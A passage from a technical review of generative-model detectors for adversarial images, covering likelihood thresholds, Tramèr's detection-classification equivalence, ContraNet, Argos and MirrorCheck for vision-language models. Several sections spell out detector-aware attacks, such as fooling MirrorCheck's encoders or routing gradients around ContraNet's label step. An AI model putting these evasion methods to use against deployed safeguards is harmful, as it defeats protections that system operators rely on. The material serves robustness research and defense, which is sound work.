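|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNIST | 99% | 1.10 |
| Digits on heavily blurred photographs | 99% | 1.67 |
| Digits on slightly blurred photographs | 99% | 3.30 |
| Digits on unblurred photographs | 98% | 4.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84% | 3.53 |

With unblurred backgrounds, the model classified 98% of the digits correctly but, as on CIFAR-10, gave blends of two images from different classes likelihoods as high as those of real images. This is good evidence that a varied background is enough to cause this failure, even when the classes are easy to tell apart. It also shows that high accuracy doesn't mean the likelihoods are useful for detecting strange images.

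The experiment measured likelihoods rather than reconstruction errors, and Fetaya and colleagues report no attacks on these digits. A class-conditional decoder would probably struggle with the same backgrounds, for the reason in the example with 3,000 extra pixels, but nobody tested one on this dataset.

### The boundary attack

Blends matter for security because the boundary attack, introduced in the previous section, produces them as it works toward the image under attack. The attack needs only the model's outputs, not its gradients.

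To make the attack avoid detection, Fetaya and colleagues added an eleventh class, "non-image", for inputs the likelihood threshold rejects. The attack usually starts from random noise, which the detector would reject, so they started it from a real image of the target class. They also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, whose detector-aware version adds a penalty for likelihoods below the threshold. The table gives the undetected rates for two versions of their model, with l2 budgets of 1.5 on MNIST and 0.13 on CIFAR-10.

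| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, standard | 0% and 1% | 0% and 0% |
| Carlini-Wagner, detector-aware | 17% and 14% | 6% and 3% |
| Boundary attack, standard | 43% and 36% | 67% and 72% |
| Boundary attack, detector-aware | 0% and 0% | 100% and 100% |

The CIFAR-10 detector looked strong against the Carlini-Wagner attack, even when that attack targeted it directly. But it missed every image from the detector-aware boundary attack, even though that attack made only tiny changes and the detector's threshold was strict enough to reject about a fifth of real test images. Testing it only with gradient-based attacks would have badly overestimated its robustness.

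The detector-aware boundary attack's 0% success rate on MNIST is also misleading, because the standard version, which ignored the detector, still got up to 43% of images past it. The detector-aware version did worse because it had to avoid the unlikely images between two digits, while the standard version could pass through them and often ended at an image that the detector accepted. An attacker would use the standard version. MNIST was easier to defend than CIFAR-10 in these tests, but the models weren't secure on it.

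### Confident mistakes in a nearly perfect model

A better model of the data wouldn't necessarily solve these problems. In the ball-and-shell construction by Fetaya and colleagues, worked through in 100 dimensions in the previous section, the model is close to the data, yet a small step from the shell into the ball makes it confidently mislabel a class 0 point as class 1 without lowering the point's likelihood.

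The proof depends on the number of dimensions, d. Let λ be the share of class 0 that lies in the ball, Δ the thickness of the shell, ε the largest allowed KL divergence between the model and the data, and 1 − δ the required confidence. The construction works when

((1 − δ)/δ)² / (1 + Δ)ᵈ < λ < ε / (d · ln(1 + Δ)).

The model is confident in its mistakes if λ is above the lower limit, and it stays close to the data if λ is below the upper limit. As the number of dimensions d grows, the lower limit shrinks exponentially but the upper one shrinks only in proportion to 1/d, so a suitable λ always exists if d is large enough. For a shell of thickness 0.1, a divergence of 0.01 and 99% confidence, no λ works in 100 dimensions. Any λ between about 0.005% and 0.05% works in 200 dimensions, and an MNIST image has 784 dimensions.

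The formal result guarantees that an attacker can do this to more than a third of inputs, and to nearly half when λ is small. But the result applies to artificial data and a model chosen to fail on it, so it doesn't show that every classifier has this weakness.

The attack is also undetectable only in the sense that it defeats rules that reject images with low likelihood. In the 100-dimensional example, the log-likelihood under class 1 is about 103 higher in the ball than for ordinary class 1 points, so a rule that also rejected unusually high likelihoods for the predicted label would catch the attack. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed a test on this principle in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. It checks whether likelihoods are typical of the model's data, not just high, and it detected unfamiliar images in several cases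 where a simple threshold had failed.

Typicality isn't a general solution, however. If the rest of class 1 occupied a region with about 1,000 times the ball's volume, the class's likelihood would be the same in both places, and the rule would detect nothing. Typicality also wouldn't help with the overlapping histograms on real images, because the likelihoods under wrong labels are already in the normal range.

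### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector that withstands every attack of size ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands every attack of size ε/2. Recognising an attacked image is therefore not as much easier than classifying it correctly as people often assume.

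The new classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on the input. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier returns its label.
2. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches within a distance of ε/2 for an image that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label.

Suppose an attacker has moved a clean image by at most ε/2. The search must find an accepted image, because the clean original is within reach. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and the detector never accepts a wrong label within that distance, so the label must be right. The argument works for any true distance measure. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 gives a detector robust at ε.

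The proof assumes a search that always finds an accepted image near a rejected one if one exists, but in practice this is a hard optimisation problem for a neural network. The result therefore doesn't provide a usable classifier, and a fast detector may still be easier to build than a fast robust classifier.

Tramèr argued that this possibility was little reassurance, because nobody knew how to turn extra computation at test time into robustness. Diffusion classifiers have since weakened that argument slightly. The combined system of Chen and colleagues is about five percentage points more accurate under l-infinity attacks than the best adversarially trained network in their comparison, but takes more than 100 times as long per image.

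The result is most useful for checking whether a detector's reported performance is plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors, and the reported results for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. For example, the CIFAR-10 results for Deep Bayes implied a classifier with at least 80% accuracy under attacks of 13/255, where the best robust classifier reached 44%. Most of the 14 evaluations used only fixed attacks that didn't target the detector.

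The three-check capsule network passes this test. On CIFAR-10, it mislabelled 7.4% of clean images, flagged 5% of them, and missed 28.9% of detector-aware attacks at a budget of 8/255. Even if these errors never overlap, 58.7% of images are free of them. A classifier with 58.7% accuracy at 4/255 would have been unremarkable, since the best one Tramèr measured reached 79%. The reported result is therefore believable, but it covers only targeted attacks, and stronger attacks could worsen it.

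This means a detector is unlikely to be an easy way around the difficulty of classifying photographs robustly. A reconstruction test that caught nearly all attacks on CIFAR-10 would also be a breakthrough in classification, leaving aside the computation needed for the search.

### Changing the distance

One remedy is to compare features instead of pixels. A network trained on photographs can produce similar features for two pictures of the same fence even if one is shifted, so the feature distance can be small when the pixel distance is large. Some later detectors use learned distances of this kind.

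But a feature distance can only measure differences that the network has learned to represent. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Because training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped. A distance-based detector separated the dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

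They also found that irrelevant features add noise to the distance, much as background pixels do. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average for their ImageNet models. But choosing those directions required examples of the images to be detected, and the directions that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images often made detection worse on another.

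Another option is to keep the background pixels but give them less weight. The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) describes a diffusion classifier that uses a soft mask to give more weight to denoising errors on the object. In the example with 3,000 background pixels, if each one counts a hundredth as much as an object pixel, the errors of correctly labelled images range from 0.26 to 0.36. A wrong label gives an error of at least 1.29, so the two groups are clearly separated again.

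Masking depends on finding the object without already knowing the right label. If the mask comes from the predicted label, a wrong label could place it over the wrong part of the picture. An attacker could also try to move the mask off the object.

### Cancelling the background

A likelihood ratio tries to remove the background's contribution altogether. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) compares the main model, p, with a background model, p₀, trained on randomly corrupted images. If an image consists of an independent foreground F and background B, then

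log(p(x) / p₀(x)) = log(p(F) / p₀(F)) + log(p(B) / p₀(B)).

If both models give the background the same likelihood, the last term disappears and only the foreground term remains. This method improved the detection of unfamiliar images and DNA sequences.

*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) objects that both models must capture the background equally well, and that the background model needs extra training and two extra settings. It instead corrects for the image's complexity, which can be estimated from the size of the compressed image file. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) notes that this correction can also be read as a likelihood ratio.

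The simplest ratio for checking a label compares one label with another. In the average scene from the example, the squared error is 7.52 under A and 9.12 under B. The difference of 1.60 is the same for plain and busy backgrounds. The local best check and generative classifiers both make this kind of comparison, so they avoid the main problem with a single threshold.

Such a comparison can't detect an image that fits every class equally badly. It also depends on the decoder reconstructing the background equally well under each label. In the example, if the squared background error were about 21% higher under A than under B, it would outweigh the difference in the object's error and reverse the result.

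#### Evidence from text-to-image models

Real generators treat backgrounds differently depending on the label. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) tested a diffusion classifier based on the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 2 on 20 ImageNet classes, using a written description as the label for each class. They compared it with OpenCLIP, which uses the same text encoder but matches images to text directly.

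| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Regenerated from the class name | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| Altered in colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Altered in texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| Removed | 81.3% | 97.1% |

A background that suited the class raised the diffusion classifier's accuracy by more than five points, and an altered texture lowered it by 19. These effects would have been small if the background error were the same under every description, because it would then cancel out. Reconstruction errors were larger on the background than on the object at every noise level. Fathi and colleagues found the same general pattern in Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different architecture.

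They also tested whether large objects dominate the score. Each picture contained two to five objects, and the classifier had to choose between a correct caption and one with a single object changed. It was right 95.3% of the time when the wrong caption changed the largest object, but only 58.5% when it changed a smaller one. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell less, from 99.7% to 76.8%. Word order also differed between the two conditions, but further analysis pointed to size as the main cause. Small objects have little influence on a sum over pixels, as in the four-pixel example.

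These results seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, whose diffusion classifiers handled misleading backgrounds in Waterbirds much better than discriminative ones did. The difference may be due to training, since their models learned from the labelled images in each dataset, while Stable Diffusion learned from general captions, which often describe the setting as well as the object. Generative classifiers therefore don't always depend on backgrounds more than discriminative ones do, but comparing labels doesn't reliably remove the background's influence.

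### Training the model to use the label

Since likelihood alone gives a model little reason to use the label, an obvious remedy is to add a classification term to the training loss. Fetaya and colleagues used

loss = −log p(x|y) / D − log p(y|x),

where D is the number of values in an image. Dividing the first term by D stops it from overwhelming the second. On CIFAR-10, this raised the flow model's accuracy from 56.8% to 83.2%, while the bits per value rose from 3.47 to 3.54. That is about 215 extra bits per image, far more than the 3.3 bits a label can save. For PixelCNN++, a similar change raised accuracy from 25.5% to 85.8% at a cost of about 890 bits per image.

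The extra classification term fixed classification but not detection. The model with 83.2% accuracy was one of the two that missed every detector-aware boundary attack on CIFAR-10. Once the right class is ahead by about 20 bits, the term is almost zero, so training does little to widen the gap to the hundreds of bits that a likelihood threshold would need.

Adversarial training addresses attacks more directly. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) notes that the competitive models on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, rely on it. The paper uses diffusion models to supply extra training images and to guide the classifier's internal features, which improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The finished classifier doesn't need to run a generator, so it avoids the computation that reconstruction requires at test time.

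### Whether newer generators change the picture

Better generators have made generative classifiers much more robust. In CIFAR-10 tests by Chen and colleagues, two older generative classifiers, HybViT and JEM, had accuracies of 0% and 8.2% under l-infinity attacks of 8/255. Their diffusion classifier with the clean-up step reached 75.7%. *CausalDiff* (2024), which uses a diffusion model to separate an image's underlying factors, reports 83.0% under attacks of the same size and 90.2% on clean images. The attack used approximate gradients, so a stronger one might lower the 83.0% figure.

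The gains in classification don't carry over to likelihood thresholds. Older generative models often gave simple images from other datasets a higher likelihood than the complex images they had trained on. For example, models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to the house numbers in SVHN. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) found the same failure in a diffusion model, and *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) found it in rectified flows, a newer type of generative model related to diffusion models.

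In a 2025 study, Li and colleagues tried to detect unfamiliar images using the denoising loss of a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet. The loss detected unfamiliar plants and animals reasonably well but failed badly on close-up photographs of textures. A more accurate model didn't necessarily detect better. When the researchers deliberately worsened a simple model of ImageNet features, it fit ordinary images less well but got steadily better at detecting unfamiliar ones.

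They attribute this to a missing probability. To judge whether an image is unfamiliar, a detector needs to know how probable it is among both familiar and unfamiliar images, but a generator trained on familiar images supplies only the first probability. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that likelihood alone is the best possible score if unfamiliar images are spread uniformly over the whole space. Real textures and house numbers, however, are very different from uniform noise. A wrong label is easier to detect in this respect, because the alternatives are the other labels, and a class-conditional generator can score the image under each of them.

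## Detectors built on stronger image generators

The capsule detector trains its classifier and decoder together, so using it requires replacing an existing classifier. Later systems leave the classifier unchanged and add a separately trained image generator, which can be much more powerful than a capsule decoder. Most of these systems also replace pixel distance with another measure.

### Redrawing a street from its label map

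Segmentation networks, which are used in self-driving cars, assign a class such as "road" or "car" to every pixel. A 1,024-by-512-pixel image gets about half a million labels, which give a generator far more information than a single label does.

Lis, Nakka and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the Unexpected via Image Resynthesis*, trained a generator to turn these label maps back into street photographs, mainly to find objects absent from the segmentation network's training data, such as lost cargo. The network has no label for a tyre in the road, so it may label those pixels "road", and the redrawn scene will show an empty road.

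The label map doesn't record colours or textures, so the generator may redraw a red car in blue. Subtracting the redrawn scene from the photograph would therefore flag many correctly labelled objects. Lis and colleagues instead trained a discrepancy network, which receives the photograph, the redrawn scene and the label map, and marks the pixels that seem to have a wrong label. To make training examples, they gave random wrong labels to some objects in correct maps and redrew the scenes. The network learned to find those objects, so training required no examples of unexpected objects.

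The discrepancy network detected unexpected objects better than methods based on autoencoders or on the segmentation network's uncertainty. It sometimes missed an object that resembled the class the segmentation network had assigned to it, such as an animal labelled "person".

Lis and colleagues used a simpler comparison to detect attacks. They described both images by the directions of the edges in each region, measured the distance between the two descriptions, and trained a logistic regression to tell clean images from attacked ones by that distance. AUROC was 0.98 or higher on Cityscapes, the generator's training dataset, and between 0.90 and 1.00 on another set of street scenes.

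These scores partly reflect how drastic the attacks were. Some made the network assign one random class to every pixel, and the others shifted every label by a fixed offset, so the redrawn scenes looked nothing like the originals. An attacker who wanted to hide only one pedestrian would leave most of the label map correct, and the distance over the whole image would probably change much less.

### How much of the original the generator receives

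Lis and colleagues rejected autoencoders because they found that these tend to output a lower-quality copy of the input, regardless of its content. A generator that receives too much of the original image can copy it without using the label, but one that receives too little can't redraw even a correctly labelled image.

Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, ran into the problem of too little information. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator to draw realistic pictures and a discriminator to tell them from real ones. Their generator G receives only a label and a list of random numbers, z. To test an image x with predicted label ĉ, they search for the numbers that bring the drawing closest to it:

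S = min over z of ‖x − G(z | ĉ)‖².

Detectors were scored by the area under the ROC curve up to a false positive rate of 20%. A perfect detector scores 0.2 and random guessing scores 0.02. The generator's reconstruction error scored 0.15 to 0.16 on MNIST but 0.018 to 0.025 on CIFAR-10, which is close to guessing. Clean CIFAR-10 photographs also had large errors, because the generator couldn't reproduce such varied images.

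Wang and colleagues also trained a generator that receives the whole image and no label. It redrew attacked CIFAR-10 images with about a tenth of the squared error of Defense-GAN, an earlier method that searches for a suitable z. Redrawing the attacked images that the team's detector had caught let the classifier label 85% to 88% of them correctly. But because the generator reproduces attacked images this well without using the label, it would be a poor basis for a test that relies on large reconstruction errors.

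ContraNet, the part of *MixDefense* that handles small perturbations, gives its generator a compressed code of the image as well as the predicted label. The code supplies details such as color and setting. With only the label "bird", a generator might draw a yellow bird in a tree when the photograph shows a red bird in flight. To keep the generator from relying on the code alone, ContraNet feeds the label into each of the generator's layers and trains the generator against a discriminator that checks whether the picture fits the label.

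Argos keeps some of the original pixels. Kiani, Awan and colleagues (2021), in *Two Souls in an Adversarial Image*, use an autoregressive model to redraw parts of the image, pixel by pixel, under the predicted label. For an image with 32 rows, Argos makes three altered copies, which the paper calls views:

- One view keeps rows 1 to 8 and redraws rows 9 to 16.
- Another keeps rows 1 to 16 and redraws rows 17 to 24.
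- Another keeps rows 1 to 24 and redraws rows 25 to 32.

Each view copies its remaining rows from the original. A fourth view combines the three redrawn strips with the original top eight rows.

Kiani and colleagues chose short strips because the drawing gets worse farther from the original pixels, even when the label is right. With the wrong label, the strips often mix two objects. For example, when the classifier mistook an attacked "go straight" sign for "go straight or turn right", one view combined features of both signs. Argos never redraws the top quarter of the image, so it can miss a contradiction that appears only there.

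### Replacing pixel distance

Even a good generator won't reproduce every pixel, so the comparison has to ignore harmless differences while still noticing a change of class. ContraNet learns this from examples. Its designers reconstruct each clean training image x once with the correct label, giving x⁺, and once with a wrong label, giving x⁻. They then train a network M, which turns each image into a list of numbers, to reduce the loss

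max(0, d(M(x), M(x⁺)) − d(M(x), M(x⁻)) + margin),

where d is an ordinary distance. Suppose x is 0.4 from the correct reconstruction and 0.5 from the wrong one, and the margin is 0.2. The loss is then 0.1, and it reaches zero only when the wrong reconstruction is at least 0.2 further away than the correct one.

*MixDefense* tested ContraNet on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of photographs of German traffic signs, using standard attacks and equal numbers of clean and attacked images. Against attacks with a small l-infinity budget, ContraNet generally classified at least 85% of the images correctly as clean or attacked. The full system adds a separate noise detector for larger perturbations. With both parts running, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 94.3% to 90.3%.

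They expected ContraNet to do worse on ImageNet, where the classes are less distinct and one photograph can fit several labels. A more powerful generator wouldn't remove that ambiguity.

Kiani and colleagues combine four scores in Argos, only two of which use the redrawn views. One of these measures the distance between the classifier's internal features for the original image and for the combined view, and the other measures how much the classifier's output probabilities change across the views. The remaining two are the likelihood of the image and the likelihood of its features under the predicted class. The table gives the AUROC of each score on CIFAR-10. DeepFool is an attack that looks for a very small change that moves the image across the classifier's decision boundary, and the last column is for an attack that also targets the detector.

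| Score | DeepFool | PGD, budget 4/255 | Carlini-Wagner | Detector-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature distance to the combined view | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Change in output across the views | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Likelihood of the image | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Likelihood of the features | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| All four | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The redrawn views helped mainly against the detector-aware attack and added little against standard attacks. The image's likelihood alone detected PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks about as well as all four scores together, and the likelihood of the features nearly matched the full system on DeepFool.

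Across three datasets, Argos caught an average of 80.7% of successful attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. It was worse at detecting ordinary mistakes, with an AUROC of 0.84 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.97 for attacks. It once accepted a tanker truck labelled "aeroplane" because the shiny tank looked like part of a wing, so the generative model could continue the picture plausibly under the wrong label.

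Wang and colleagues got their best CIFAR-10 results without reconstruction. Their discriminator estimates how likely an image is to be real and how likely it is to belong to the predicted class. Together, these estimates scored 0.18 to 0.19 out of 0.2, and adding the generator's reconstruction error lowered the score. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the discriminator scored 0.15 to 0.16. A GAN can therefore be a good detector even if its reconstructions don't help, because judging whether an image fits a class is easier than reconstructing it.

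### From an image to a caption and back

Vision-language models answer questions about images or describe them in words, so they don't choose from a fixed list of labels. Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, extended the reconstruction test to these models. Their detector takes three steps:

1. The model under test writes a caption for the image.
2. A text-to-image diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, draws a new picture from the caption.
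3. An image encoder turns both pictures into lists of numbers, a and b, and the detector flags the input if their cosine similarity, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), is below a threshold.

The generator receives only the caption, so it can't copy the input. Even if the caption is correct, the new picture will almost certainly be far from the original in pixel distance, because a caption such as "a dog on a beach" fits pictures with many different breeds, poses, weather conditions and camera angles. The encoder helps because it gives similar numbers to pictures with similar content. In one configuration, the average similarity for UniDiffuser, one of the models tested, was 0.72 for clean images and 0.50 for attacked ones.

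Tolerating these differences also makes the test less precise. If two different dogs on two different beaches count as a match, a caption that gets the breed or the number of dogs wrong may pass. The method should work best when an attack changes the main subject of the caption.

The table shows the accuracy of a randomised version of MirrorCheck and two other detectors on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so guessing would score 0.50. CIDER also uses a diffusion model, but only to remove noise from the image. It then checks how much the match between image and text has changed. JailGuard alters the input in several ways and compares the model's answers, without using a generator.

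| Model under attack | Attack | MirrorCheck | CIDER | JailGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | AttackVLM, transfer | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| BLIP-2 | AttackVLM, query | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| LLaVA | Attack-MMFM | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| OpenFlamingo | Attack-MMFM | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| MiniGPT-4 | AttackVLM, transfer | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

MirrorCheck did clearly worse than the alternatives on MiniGPT-4 and slightly worse on OpenFlamingo, although Fares and colleagues describe it as consistently better. On MiniGPT-4, attacked images had an average similarity of 0.57, compared with 0.65 for clean ones. If these attacks often left the caption mostly correct, MirrorCheck was right to accept some of the images, but the other detectors' higher scores suggest that the attacks were detectable.

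The method also works with ordinary classifiers if the generator creates an image from the predicted class name. In tests on two classifiers, the method's accuracy against standard attacks was between 72% and 86%.

These accuracies are hard to compare with detection rates at a fixed 5% false positive rate. MirrorCheck recommends the threshold that maximises the difference between the detection rate and the false positive rate. Choosing this threshold requires examples of attacks, and it can produce many false alarms. A detector with 85% accuracy, for example, could catch 85% of attacks and flag 15% of clean images.

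#### Attacking the encoder as well

An attacker can get past MirrorCheck by fooling its encoder. If the caption says "cat" but the photograph shows a dog, the attacker can change the photograph until its embedding is similar to that of a cat picture, while it can still look like a dog to people. Small perturbations can mislead the encoder just as they mislead a classifier, because both are neural networks.

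Some attacks could fool the detector without targeting it. AttackVLM changes an image until an encoder gives it features similar to those of a chosen target picture, and the vision-language model then describes the target. If MirrorCheck used the same encoder to compare the attacked image with a picture generated from that description, the two would match, and the perturbation could fool both the model and the detector.

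MirrorCheck therefore averages the similarity over several encoders. Its randomised version picks the encoders and generator at random for each image and adds a little noise to the encoders' weights. As with MagNet's random choice of autoencoders, an attacker can still try to fool the detector, but the attack has to work on many networks at once.

### How thoroughly the detector-aware attacks tested these systems

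Several designers argue that their systems are hard to attack because some step has no usable gradient. Lis and colleagues make this argument about their edge comparison, but they report no detector-aware attack. Attackers can often get around such a step by replacing it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, or by using an attack that needs no gradients, such as the boundary attack.

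In ContraNet, the classifier passes only its predicted label to the detector. Choosing the class with the largest score has no useful gradient, so the designers conclude that a gradient-based attack can't cover the whole system. But in a targeted attack, the attacker already knows which label t the classifier should output and can treat it as fixed:

minimise ℓ(f(x′), t) + λ · d(M(x′), M(G(E(x′), t))).

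Here ℓ is the classifier's loss on the target label, E is ContraNet's encoder, G is its generator, and λ sets the importance of evading the detector. Both terms have ordinary gradients with respect to the attacked image x′, which is how targeted R-PGD avoids the same obstacle.

The detector-aware test in *MixDefense* was much narrower. It used one-step FGSM to alter pictures of a stop sign so that ContraNet's reconstructions under labels such as "speed limit 30" would resemble the input. The reconstructions still showed the sign named by the label. Altering the generator's code directly, by up to 0.3, gave the same result. That limit contradicts the paper's description of this second attack as the strongest possible because it puts no restrictions on the code.

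The pictures are good evidence that the generator uses the label. They don't show how often the detector would catch an attack, because the test covered only a few examples, reported no detection rate and didn't target the learned distance. Traffic signs are also an easy case, with simple, distinct designs and little background. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025), a paper on another detector, cites a 2022 follow-up by the same team, so the 2021 test shouldn't be taken as the final evidence on ContraNet.

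The detector-aware attack on Argos, with a budget of 8/255, targeted the classifier and the two likelihood scores. Kiani and colleagues left out the two scores based on redrawn views because an attacker has no direct access to the views. But an attacker who has the model's weights can generate similar views. These views would differ each time because the model picks pixels at random, but the attacker could average over many of them and use approximate gradients.

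Argos caught 71% of the successful attacks on CIFAR-10 and 45% on a 16-class subset of ImageNet. Since nearly all the attacks fooled the classifier, about 26% of all attacked images on CIFAR-10 and 53% on the ImageNet subset passed undetected. On CIFAR-10, the attack pushed the AUROC of the feature likelihood down to 0.31, worse than guessing, while the feature distance to the combined view reached 0.93 (see the earlier table). Argos's apparent robustness therefore depends mostly on a score that the attack didn't target.

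Wang and colleagues used exact gradients through both the classifier and the discriminator. With no limit on the perturbation, they could make every image receive the target label and pass the detector. This isn't surprising, because an unlimited attacker could turn the image into a real photograph of the target class. Fooling both networks took a larger perturbation than fooling the classifier alone. (Their printed formula would make the detector more likely to flag the image, but this is probably a misprint, since the attack worked.) The result applies only to the discriminator version, which doesn't reconstruct anything, so it is little evidence of how well reconstruction would resist such an attack.

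The attack on MirrorCheck covered the full chain from caption to generated picture to encoder, but it approximated the text step because a caption's separate words block the gradient. Fares and colleagues trained a small network on 34,000 examples to convert the captioning model's internal features into the generator's input. The attack used real captions to generate pictures and the small network to calculate gradients. It also averaged over the detector's random choices and targeted all ten encoders. With an attack budget of 8/255 and seven or more encoders, the detector's accuracy stayed above 98%.

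There are two reasons to doubt this figure. The test used only ten pairs of images and targets, and even a detector that caught all ten attacks could have a true miss rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. The detector also did better than against a standard attack on the same captioning model, where its accuracy with ten encoders was about 92%. An attacker who knows about the detector should be harder to catch, so the approximate gradients may have been too inaccurate to guide the attack well.

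Fares and colleagues report that MirrorCheck also withstood an attack with a different objective. In principle, an attacker could also skip the text step by choosing a false caption, generating several pictures from it in advance, and moving the attacked image's features towards the pictures' features in every encoder. Similar feature matching defeated deep Bayes, although that attack had to fool only one feature network.

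### Time per image

Reported running times differ by a factor of several thousand. The measurements come from different graphics cards and image sizes, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Detector | Time per image | Time for a million images on one card |
|---|---|---|
| GAN discriminator, CIFAR-10 | 0.002 s | 33 minutes |
| Argos, 32 by 32 pixels | 1.1 s | 12 days |
| GAN generator search, CIFAR-10 | 12.9 s | 149 days |
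| MirrorCheck | 15 s | 174 days |

ContraNet reportedly uses about 1.8 billion arithmetic operations per CIFAR-10 image, but no running time is reported. It should be fast because it runs each of its networks only a small, fixed number of times. The GAN search and Argos each take more than a second per image, as do diffusion classifiers. The GAN search is slow because it repeatedly adjusts the generator's input, and Argos is slow because it draws pixels one at a time.

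In MirrorCheck, captioning takes about 0.2 seconds, generating the image 5 seconds and comparing the features 10 seconds. Fares and colleagues say that cutting the generation steps from 50 to 10 reduces the total to 1.2 seconds with little loss of accuracy. Fewer generation steps wouldn't shorten the 10-second comparison, so they must have changed something else too.

Some newer detectors for vision-language models avoid generating pictures. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) measure how closely an image matches each of a large set of general text descriptions, and train a small network to recognise unusual patterns of matches. The detector worked well on the kinds of attack it had trained on and kept much of that performance on new kinds.

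*VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) saves time by running a quick test first. It crops, blurs, masks or compresses an image in ten ways and checks whether the encoder's features stay similar. About 95% of clean images pass and need no further checks. If an image fails, the model captions the original and all ten altered copies, and the system compares the captions. If they still disagree, a large language model combines them into one.

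A fast first test could also make MirrorCheck more practical. If only 5% of clean images needed the full 15-second check, the average time for clean images would fall to about 0.75 seconds, plus the time for the first test. But an attacked image that passed the first test would never reach the generator, so an attacker would only need to fool the vision-language model and the first test.
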